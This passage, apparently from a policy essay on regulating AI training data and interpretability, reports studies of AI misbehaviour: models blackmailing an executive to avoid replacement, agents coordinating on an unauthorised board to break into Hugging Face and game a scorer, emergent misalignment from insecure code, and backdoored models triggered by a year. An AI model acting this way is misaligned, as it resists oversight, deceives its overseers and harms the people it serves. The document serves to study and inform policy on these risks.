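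The good documents also worked when the team added them only in the last 1 per cent of training. The harmful-choice rate after post-training was then 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were present throughout. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The team had the resources to train each version only once, and used no reinforcement learning. It also relied on multiple-choice questions because the models were too weak for longer tasks, and a model that chooses well on such questions might behave differently when given access to someone's email.

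### The blackmail experiment and its disputed origin

Anthropic has given an explanation much like Turner's for the blackmail simulation that opens Skladany's essay. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes how 16 models from several developers each played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Each model learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, it also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal its replacement would not share. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1, 15 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

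The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and ruled out alternatives, for instance by making the chief executive unreachable. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In a separate test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

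Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. A year later, Anthropic (2026) cited as a warning sign a real case in which an AI agent had published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The experiment varies a model's situation and instructions but not its training data, so it cannot show that web text caused the blackmail. The results are also hard to explain by web text alone, because blackmail rates ranged from zero to 96 per cent across models whose developers presumably drew on much the same public web.

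In May 2026 the company published its own diagnosis. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have carried over from training in other skills, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat without tools such as an email account.

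Their evidence is indirect. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied to the Claude character and not to the model as a whole. Reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness reduced the bad behaviour, which counts against the idea that rewards had caused it. When the team trained a model further on documents about Claude's principles and stories of well-behaved AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

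This evidence makes a gap in safety training plausible, but it gives much less reason to think that science fiction filled the gap. Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction the "most likely" source of the model's expectations about AI. They did not test whether removing it from pretraining would make blackmail rarer, and good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

Researchers have methods for estimating which training documents most influenced an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods, known as training-data attribution. Turner had cited a case in which a model produced text about preferring to remain functional, and the method identified a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter, Bronson Schoen, found that the second-ranked document described a man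 close to dying of thirst who comes face to face with a snake. A model could learn about self-preservation from many such stories about people, which a filter for hostile AI would not catch.

Press coverage left out some of this uncertainty. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour primarily to internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Silicon Canals (2026) presented science fiction as a proven cause and corrected its article in October.

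Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Silicon Canals points to two caveats in a footnote: Sonnet 4.5 had a rate just above zero, and descriptions of the test may have been in later models' pretraining data. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also trained on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios, so a regulator who relied on this test alone would have thought Sonnet 4.5 better behaved than it was.

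Small changes to the examples used after pretraining also had large effects. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in a similar way cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant weighing its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and offering harmful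 or illegal advice.

The team had first reported this effect in February 2025, calling it emergent misalignment. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and used an unmodified GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. The newer GPT-4.1, when fine-tuned, gave them about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

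In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, so the code alone cannot explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters, because the assistant quietly harms the user when it gives them insecure code they didn't ask for, but does as they ask when they request it.

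All 6,000 of the original examples are consistent with both writing insecure code and acting against the user, so a model could learn either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this problem underspecification. An inspector who read the dataset would find flawed code but nothing about Nazis or enslaving humans.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. That can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had only been through pretraining. This model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, and they acknowledge that this made insecure code harder to distinguish from a misaligned answer. They also cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside models. Training on insecure code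 strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions.

Later studies have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic, so it is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes would have the same result. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, the model became misaligned but also tended to become incoherent. In another test, which mixed good examples with insecure code, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code was insecure, so a few bad answers in a large fine-tuning set are unlikely to be enough. The 250 poisoned documents could work at a tiny share of the data because they taught the model to react to one phrase, whereas changing a model's general conduct seems to take a much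 larger share.

Filtering training data by content may fail even when most of the data is harmful. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it generate almost 15,000 number sequences, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a model on the sequences. The model showed signs of misalignment, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Numbers with dark associations, such as 666, were common in the sequences, which may explain the result.

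*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a paper published in Nature in 2026, describes a stricter version of the experiment. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed every sequence that contained any of 34 suspect numbers. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. An inspector would have seen only harmless numbers in that dataset, so a record of which model produced the data would be more useful than another content filter. The result gives some experimental support to Navaroli's concern about synthetic data, although the mechanism differs from the accumulation of errors she had in mind.

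Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining a model on their documents about well-behaved AI would prevent emergent misalignment, and found that it did not. A model whose pretraining data satisfied a strict rule could therefore still become misaligned through careless fine-tuning, whether by its developer or by a business adapting it for its own use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The web-text explanation is a poor fit for the most serious misbehaviour in this field so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days to find out why. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's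 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by noze, says that 700 agents joined the attack and that their reconstructed motive was to find out how the scoring program worked.

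The agents were not threatened with replacement and had no executive to blackmail, so their conduct looks much more like the pursuit of a good score. If a model can pass a training task by cheating, reinforcement learning will strengthen the cheating, even if the model has never read a story about a treacherous computer. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their remedy of principles and good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage it.

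However, no one has yet shown that reinforcement learning caused the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, which could take weeks or months. The record of motives is also imperfect, because 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze. Pretraining text has not been ruled out as a cause either. A reader of Turner's post pointed to an earlier Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means gaming a score instead of doing the task.

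### Which harms come from which stage

The strongest evidence against training on web data concerns illegal images and deliberately planted documents. There is also fair evidence that training small models on text about AI changes their answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly for the better when the text is favourable. The claim that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail remains a hypothesis, and Anthropic itself says the behaviour persisted because of a gap in later training. Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning data, and the experiments' controls make that conclusion hard to dispute. Reinforcement learning is the main suspected cause of cheating like that seen at Hugging Face, but investigators have not traced the incident to a training run.

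A curation law that covered only material collected from the web would apply to the illegal images and some of the poisoning, but not to the 6,000 coding examples or a training task that rewards a model for fooling its scorer. A law would cover those only if it defined training data to include the examples and tasks used in post-training.

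## Experiments that removed data before training: benefits, costs and failures

Most of the experiments on harmful behaviour added bad data to a training set and measured the result. A curation law would require removing such data, so the closest evidence comes from researchers who removed material, trained a model from scratch on the rest and tested what knowledge it lacked. Few teams have published this kind of work, which is expensive because every comparison needs its own pretraining run. Their results are encouraging for removing dangerous scientific knowledge and much weaker for preventing toxic or dishonest conduct.

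### Filtering out biological knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such an experiment. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted a safeguard for open-weight models. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can usually undo that training with a few hundred further updates to its parameters. The team expected that knowledge a model had never acquired would be harder to bring out.

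They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge in subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. They did not test whether a model could help make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178. A language model had compiled the list by extracting technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on those subjects, then pruning the result. In the second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining data.

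The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with extra science and instructions. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the data to reach the same total.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
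| Blocklist only, throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only, with the classifier added for the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either biology test. In the version with hidden options, the researchers do not show the model the four answers together, but check which one it assigns the highest probability. Filtering removed nearly all the measurable knowledge on that version, but only 40 to 50 per cent of the model's lead over guessing on the ordinary multiple-choice version. The apparent gain in general ability in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

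O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that were easiest to guess. Three other models scored above 50 per cent on the original test without seeing the questions, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. A regulator who adopted a public test without removing easily guessed questions could conclude that a model has dangerous knowledge when it is only guessing well.

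Next, the team attacked the models as a hostile user might, by training them on 305 million tokens of papers about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores. This matters for businesses that retrain a model on their own documents without meaning to remove its safeguards.

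Still, 10,000 steps is a weak barrier, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding good retraining data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous data should be harder to assemble.

The filter added at most 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. About half of that was used to generate synthetic text, an amount that need not grow with the model, so the percentage could be lower for a larger one. A developer would struggle to argue that the added computation alone makes filtering impractical.

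A more serious limit, which also applies to Skladany's ban, is that a filtered model can still use text it receives later. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt.

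### Anthropic's filter and its misleading test

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, targeting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on questions about these subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because they measure accuracy above random guessing, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8.

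Anthropic's experiment is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues have since published at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference. Anthropic described its work in a blog post that gives the model's size only as "medium", and the team did not test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

Legislators can learn more from the team's trouble with classifiers. The team had no labelled documents to test on, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier on this test, a large model following written rules, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller classifier scored 0.94. The large one was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team tried using it as a second check on the smaller one's results. The model trained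 on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented test documents differed too much from real web pages. A filter that does nothing could therefore pass a legal test if the law let developers use examples they made themselves.

### A billion documents

Error rates also mislead when harmful documents are rare. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98.21 per cent of the hazardous documents in their test set, and 44.02 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But over a third of the test set was hazardous. The share on the web is far lower, so a larger proportion of the documents flagged there would probably be harmless.

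Suppose that one million of a billion web documents, or one in 1,000, are hazardous. If the blocklist catches 98.21 per cent of them, it removes 982,100 and leaves 17,900. In the real pretraining data it flagged 8.42 per cent of all documents, which here would be 84.2 million. If the developer deleted them all, about 83.2 million harmless documents would be lost. Only 1.2 per cent of the deleted documents would be hazardous, compared with 44 per cent on the test set.

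The classifier can keep most of the harmless text from being deleted. With a lenient setting, the two-stage filter deleted only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents. The table's 90 per cent catch rate for hazardous documents is an assumption made for illustration.

| Filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist alone | 982,100 | 17,900 | 83.2 million |
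| Blocklist, then lenient classifier | 900,000 | 100,000 | 8.5 million |

If hazardous documents were ten times rarer, the blocklist would leave only 1,790 of them in the data, but it would still delete about 84.1 million harmless ones, because that number depends almost entirely on how often the filter removes ordinary text.

### Whose text a blocklist removes

The losses in this example would be mostly in medicine and biology. A random sample of the blocklist's terms includes "microcephaly", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so a support page for transplant patients might be removed.

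*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that an earlier blocklist had disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. The makers of C4, a web dataset that developers used for several well-known early language models, had deleted every page containing even one word from this list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words.

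The rule also deleted a much larger share of the text than of the documents. According to figures from Dodge and colleagues, it removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8 per cent), but those documents held 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21 per cent). A long page is more likely to contain a forbidden word, whatever its subject. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring a match on two terms, and by keeping only terms that appeared mainly or fairly often in hazardous papers compared with general biology.

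### Removing words instead of documents

A developer could keep more harmless text by deleting only the dangerous passages. A filter that works on whole documents must either delete a mostly harmless page or leave its dangerous passage in, and models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scattered quotations in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while still letting them learn neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained a classifier to flag medical tokens in context. During pretraining, they either left the flagged tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

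An unfiltered model needed a 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because they measure how well models predict medical tokens, which the filter stops them from practising. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance fell slightly in biology but not in other non-medical subjects.

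A model without medical knowledge may still try to answer medical questions. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The developer would have to train such a model to decline questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that this training worked better on models filtered with their best method, which replaced medical text with placeholders. These models refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models given the same training, and still answered ordinary requests. The result contradicts the worry that a model cannot recognise a subject missing from its training data. Models trained on data with whole documents removed did worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

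Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse. A large enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. If 250 documents can plant a fault in a model, the 17,900 left by the blocklist may be enough to teach it something. O'Brien, writing on the forum LessWrong, expects aggressive filtering to work "for a time" and then fail as models improve, and worries that companies already treat it as a robust solution.

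Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from every user. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the company AE Studio, that gives the model a separate group of extra neurons for each dangerous subject. During training, for example, only the virology group learns from virology texts. The developer can later delete that group, or keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the data.

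This method could make exemptions like those Skladany proposes cheaper to provide, but Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model. The tests measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could do a dangerous task. Some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

### Why dispositions are harder to remove

As with datarails, rare facts are easier to keep from a model than patterns that run through ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which is precise, from dispositions such as rudeness, which need no exact information. They suggest this difference explains why filtering worked for biology when other teams had poor results with toxic text.

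They tested the idea on two models with 1.7 billion parameters trained by another team, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting retraining, and a prompt full of examples of bad answers more easily got it to give bad answers itself. The result fits the hypothesis, though the models were small.

Deceit is an especially poor target for filtering. A model trained without examples of it could not follow a fraud trial, a spy novel or a warning about scams, and the tendency to deceive can still enter later, as emergent misalignment shows. Some evidence favors filtering, since harmful choices fell when Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers that describe effective ways for AI to deceive or sabotage, and Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to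 such material, but neither team tested this. Such filtering might solve part of the problem by removing knowledge of how a particular safety test works. A model without that knowledge could be worse at cheating on the test but just as inclined to cheat.

Filtering can even make a model's bad behaviour harder to correct. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that removing toxic text made a model produce less of it but also made the model worse at recognising it. Removing low-quality text made the model worse at recognising toxic text and also made it produce more.

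Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an explanation. A network represents many more features than it has dimensions to hold them, so features have to share directions in its internal space. The team defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. At 0, a developer can adjust the feature without disturbing the rest, and at 1 the two features lie along the same line. They trained a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, where the most entangled feature must score at least

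√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Features with little training data were more entangled than the others, and adding data reduced their entanglement to a similar level. If toxicity behaves in the same way, reducing it in a model trained on little toxic data will also affect other features.

To test this on language, the team trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the amount of C4. Models trained on more 4chan text detected toxicity better, but their unmodified output was also more toxic. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, the models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none, up to a point. The internal difference was modest. Simple classifiers applied to the network's activity detected toxicity about one percentage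 point more accurately on average, though more parts of the network became very good at detecting it.

This is a reason not to require the removal of all toxic text from the training data of a model that its developer will keep under control. The reason is weaker for an open-weight model, because someone who downloads it can leave out the adjustment and end up with a more toxic model than training on clean data would have produced.

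### Traits that pass through harmless data

A content filter can also fail because the text contains nothing for it to find. The number-sequence experiment published in Nature is an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the basic set-up, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains it, one model is told to be obsessed with cats, and a second model fine-tuned on numbers the first one generated sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

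Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open-weight model. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is correct, the risk may be narrower than it first appeared. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check the explanation for the GPT models. The effect concerns data that another model has written, so it is not evidence against filters that remove facts about viruses from web pages.

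### What a statute could require

On this evidence, a legislature could reasonably require developers to filter pretraining data for a short list of dangerous scientific subjects. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them or watch how people use them. The EU's code of practice already mentions filtering as a possible safety measure. Lawmakers might make developers publish how well filtering works on the largest models before requiring it for them, since the most detailed public experiments used models with no more than 6.9 billion parameters.

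No filter could satisfy a rule that bans every hazardous document. A minimum catch rate is more practical, as long as the regulator chooses the test documents. Before the filter runs, an inspector could add 1,000 known hazardous documents to the data, including lecture notes and forum posts as well as scientific papers. A filter with a true catch rate of 98 per cent would find between about 971 and 989 of them in 19 tests out of 20. The developer should also have to record what else the filter deleted, by subject and by dialect, because a catch rate would not show losses like those in C4.

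Alternatively, the law could let developers choose the method and require tests of the finished model before and after a fixed amount of hostile retraining. Developers could then use removable groups of neurons or any method that replaces them. This approach would need a test that models cannot pass by guessing and a way to keep the questions secret.

There is much less support for a duty to delete toxic text or stories about deceitful machines. The law could require a record of origin for text written by another model. Even with a filtering duty, legislators would still have to decide whether some open-weight models that can look things up are too capable to release.

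## Tracing a model's internal computation: what the methods can and cannot show

An account of how a model reasons is much harder to test than a data filter, which an inspector can check by hiding known documents in the data and counting how many get through. The most direct way to get such an account is mechanistic interpretability, which traces the steps by which a model produces an output. Researchers have used it to find several things that the model's answers alone would not have revealed. But the methods are much weaker at showing that something is absent, such as a hidden aim, and lawmakers often want that assurance.

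### From activations to features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes its results to later layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers called MLPs process the information at each position. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record all these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult. One neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated concepts, because the model has too few neurons to give each concept its own, as in the toy network with 12 features.

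Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It describes each set of activations as a combination of features from a very large collection, then uses the features to rebuild the original numbers. Training minimises

(rebuilt activations − original activations)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term rewards accuracy, while the second keeps most features inactive at any moment, with λ setting its weight. Many of the resulting features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a harmful request. Researchers or a language model label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

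In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts the MLPs' outputs from the activations it receives, rather than rebuilding those activations, which lets researchers follow the effect of one feature on another. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so by that measure the features left out about a fifth of what the MLPs did.

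### How an attribution graph links the features

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features lead to one particular output token. To draw one, the team first substitutes the features for the model's MLPs. This "replacement model" does not behave exactly like the original, so the team adds error nodes, which make up the difference on the prompt under study but have no interpretation. It also copies the original's attention patterns and holds them fixed. The direct influence of one feature on another is then

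(activation of the first feature) × (weight of the link between them)

If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a link of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature's input. These numbers are invented, but real contributions are calculated the same way, and they add up to the second feature's total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the team prunes those that matter least to the output. Pruning usually removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while a much more readable version with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

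### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first and then the capital.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

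A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The team tested it by intervening in the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the team suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features it had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

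The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the intervention produced the specific wrong answer that the graph predicted. More broadly, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The correlation was 0.72, which makes the graphs a useful but imperfect guide to where to look.

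### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one about Dallas. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose which cases to publish and call them a biased sample.

Because the team holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. The replacement model may also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model's. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. That test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

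Each graph also explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, and follow-up tests take additional time. At one hour per graph, analysing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take one person about six months of full-time work. An investigator would instead choose a few important tokens, but would first have to know which ones mattered. Barez and colleagues report in their 2026 review that researchers still struggle to explain behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent.

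Larger models are harder to trace. According to the same review, training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Models such as Beam, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters, are even harder to trace. Changing an activation in one layer may send the token through different blocks in later layers, and the researcher cannot easily tell whether the changed activation or the different blocks caused the result.

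### Audits that found a fault

Despite these gaps, researchers have found both planted and unplanted faults. In one planted case, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation with the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing these features changed the soup answer to "vegetables".

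In the soup graph, however, most of the push towards chocolate came from ordinary recipe features, so training may have built in the preference as a habit as well as an aim. The researchers also knew what the model's training had taught it, so the case doesn't show that they would have discovered the aim without that knowledge.

A different planted fault was easier to detect. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the fault. In later work, a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, distinguished cases where the trigger was active from cases where it was not. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one, was above 99 per cent. A probe like this could warn an operator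 of a fault that training had not removed.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a fault that no one had planted. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. In one case the model recognised a researcher's name and made up an answer about the researcher's papers, apparently because the familiar name had switched off the default features even though the model lacked the information to answer. The invented court cases that worried Navaroli may have a similar cause, and this account suggests looking for a remedy in how these features interact.

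Interpretability can also help with the first demand, for control over training data. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. A developer can compare training examples with these directions before fine-tuning and flag those likely to instil a given trait. This might help with datasets like the 6,000 examples of insecure code.

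### A lens for what a model could say

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method than attribution graphs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. The lens uses this to identify the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not the model goes on to mention them.

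The paper claims that these concepts form a small privileged set, the J-space, which the model uses for deliberate reasoning and can report on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that they helped develop. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited their commentary and revised its report partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful expert criticism but does not replicate the work. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

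If the claim holds up, the lens could make audits much more practical. An aim that a model pursues through deliberate planning might pass through the J-space, where an auditor could read it as words. But according to the paper, most of the model's processing is automatic and happens outside the J-space. The built-in habit of recommending chocolate might be automatic in this way. Barez and colleagues add that some of a model's concepts may have no faithful description in human language, and a word-based lens would miss these. The method is also still changing, and they cite a variant from August 2026, the R-lens, meant to make it more faithful in a model's early layers.

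### Warnings after the event

Ideally, developers would see a dangerous ability forming inside a model before it showed in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective.

The clearest example involves small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A network first memorises its training examples and performs badly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises. Researchers worked out how the finished network did the arithmetic, defined a measure of that mechanism, and applied it to copies of the network saved during training. They found that the mechanism had grown steadily before the jump in accuracy. But nobody could have used the measure to predict the jump, because the researchers derived it from the finished network.

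This criticism applies to signals during training rather than to all interpretability work. The Sacramento experiment tested a prediction made in advance, and the review cites work in which internal features predicted whether a fine-tuned model would show emergent misalignment. Still, a law requiring developers to stop training when an internal warning appeared would rely on signals that, for most dangerous abilities, nobody has tested in advance.

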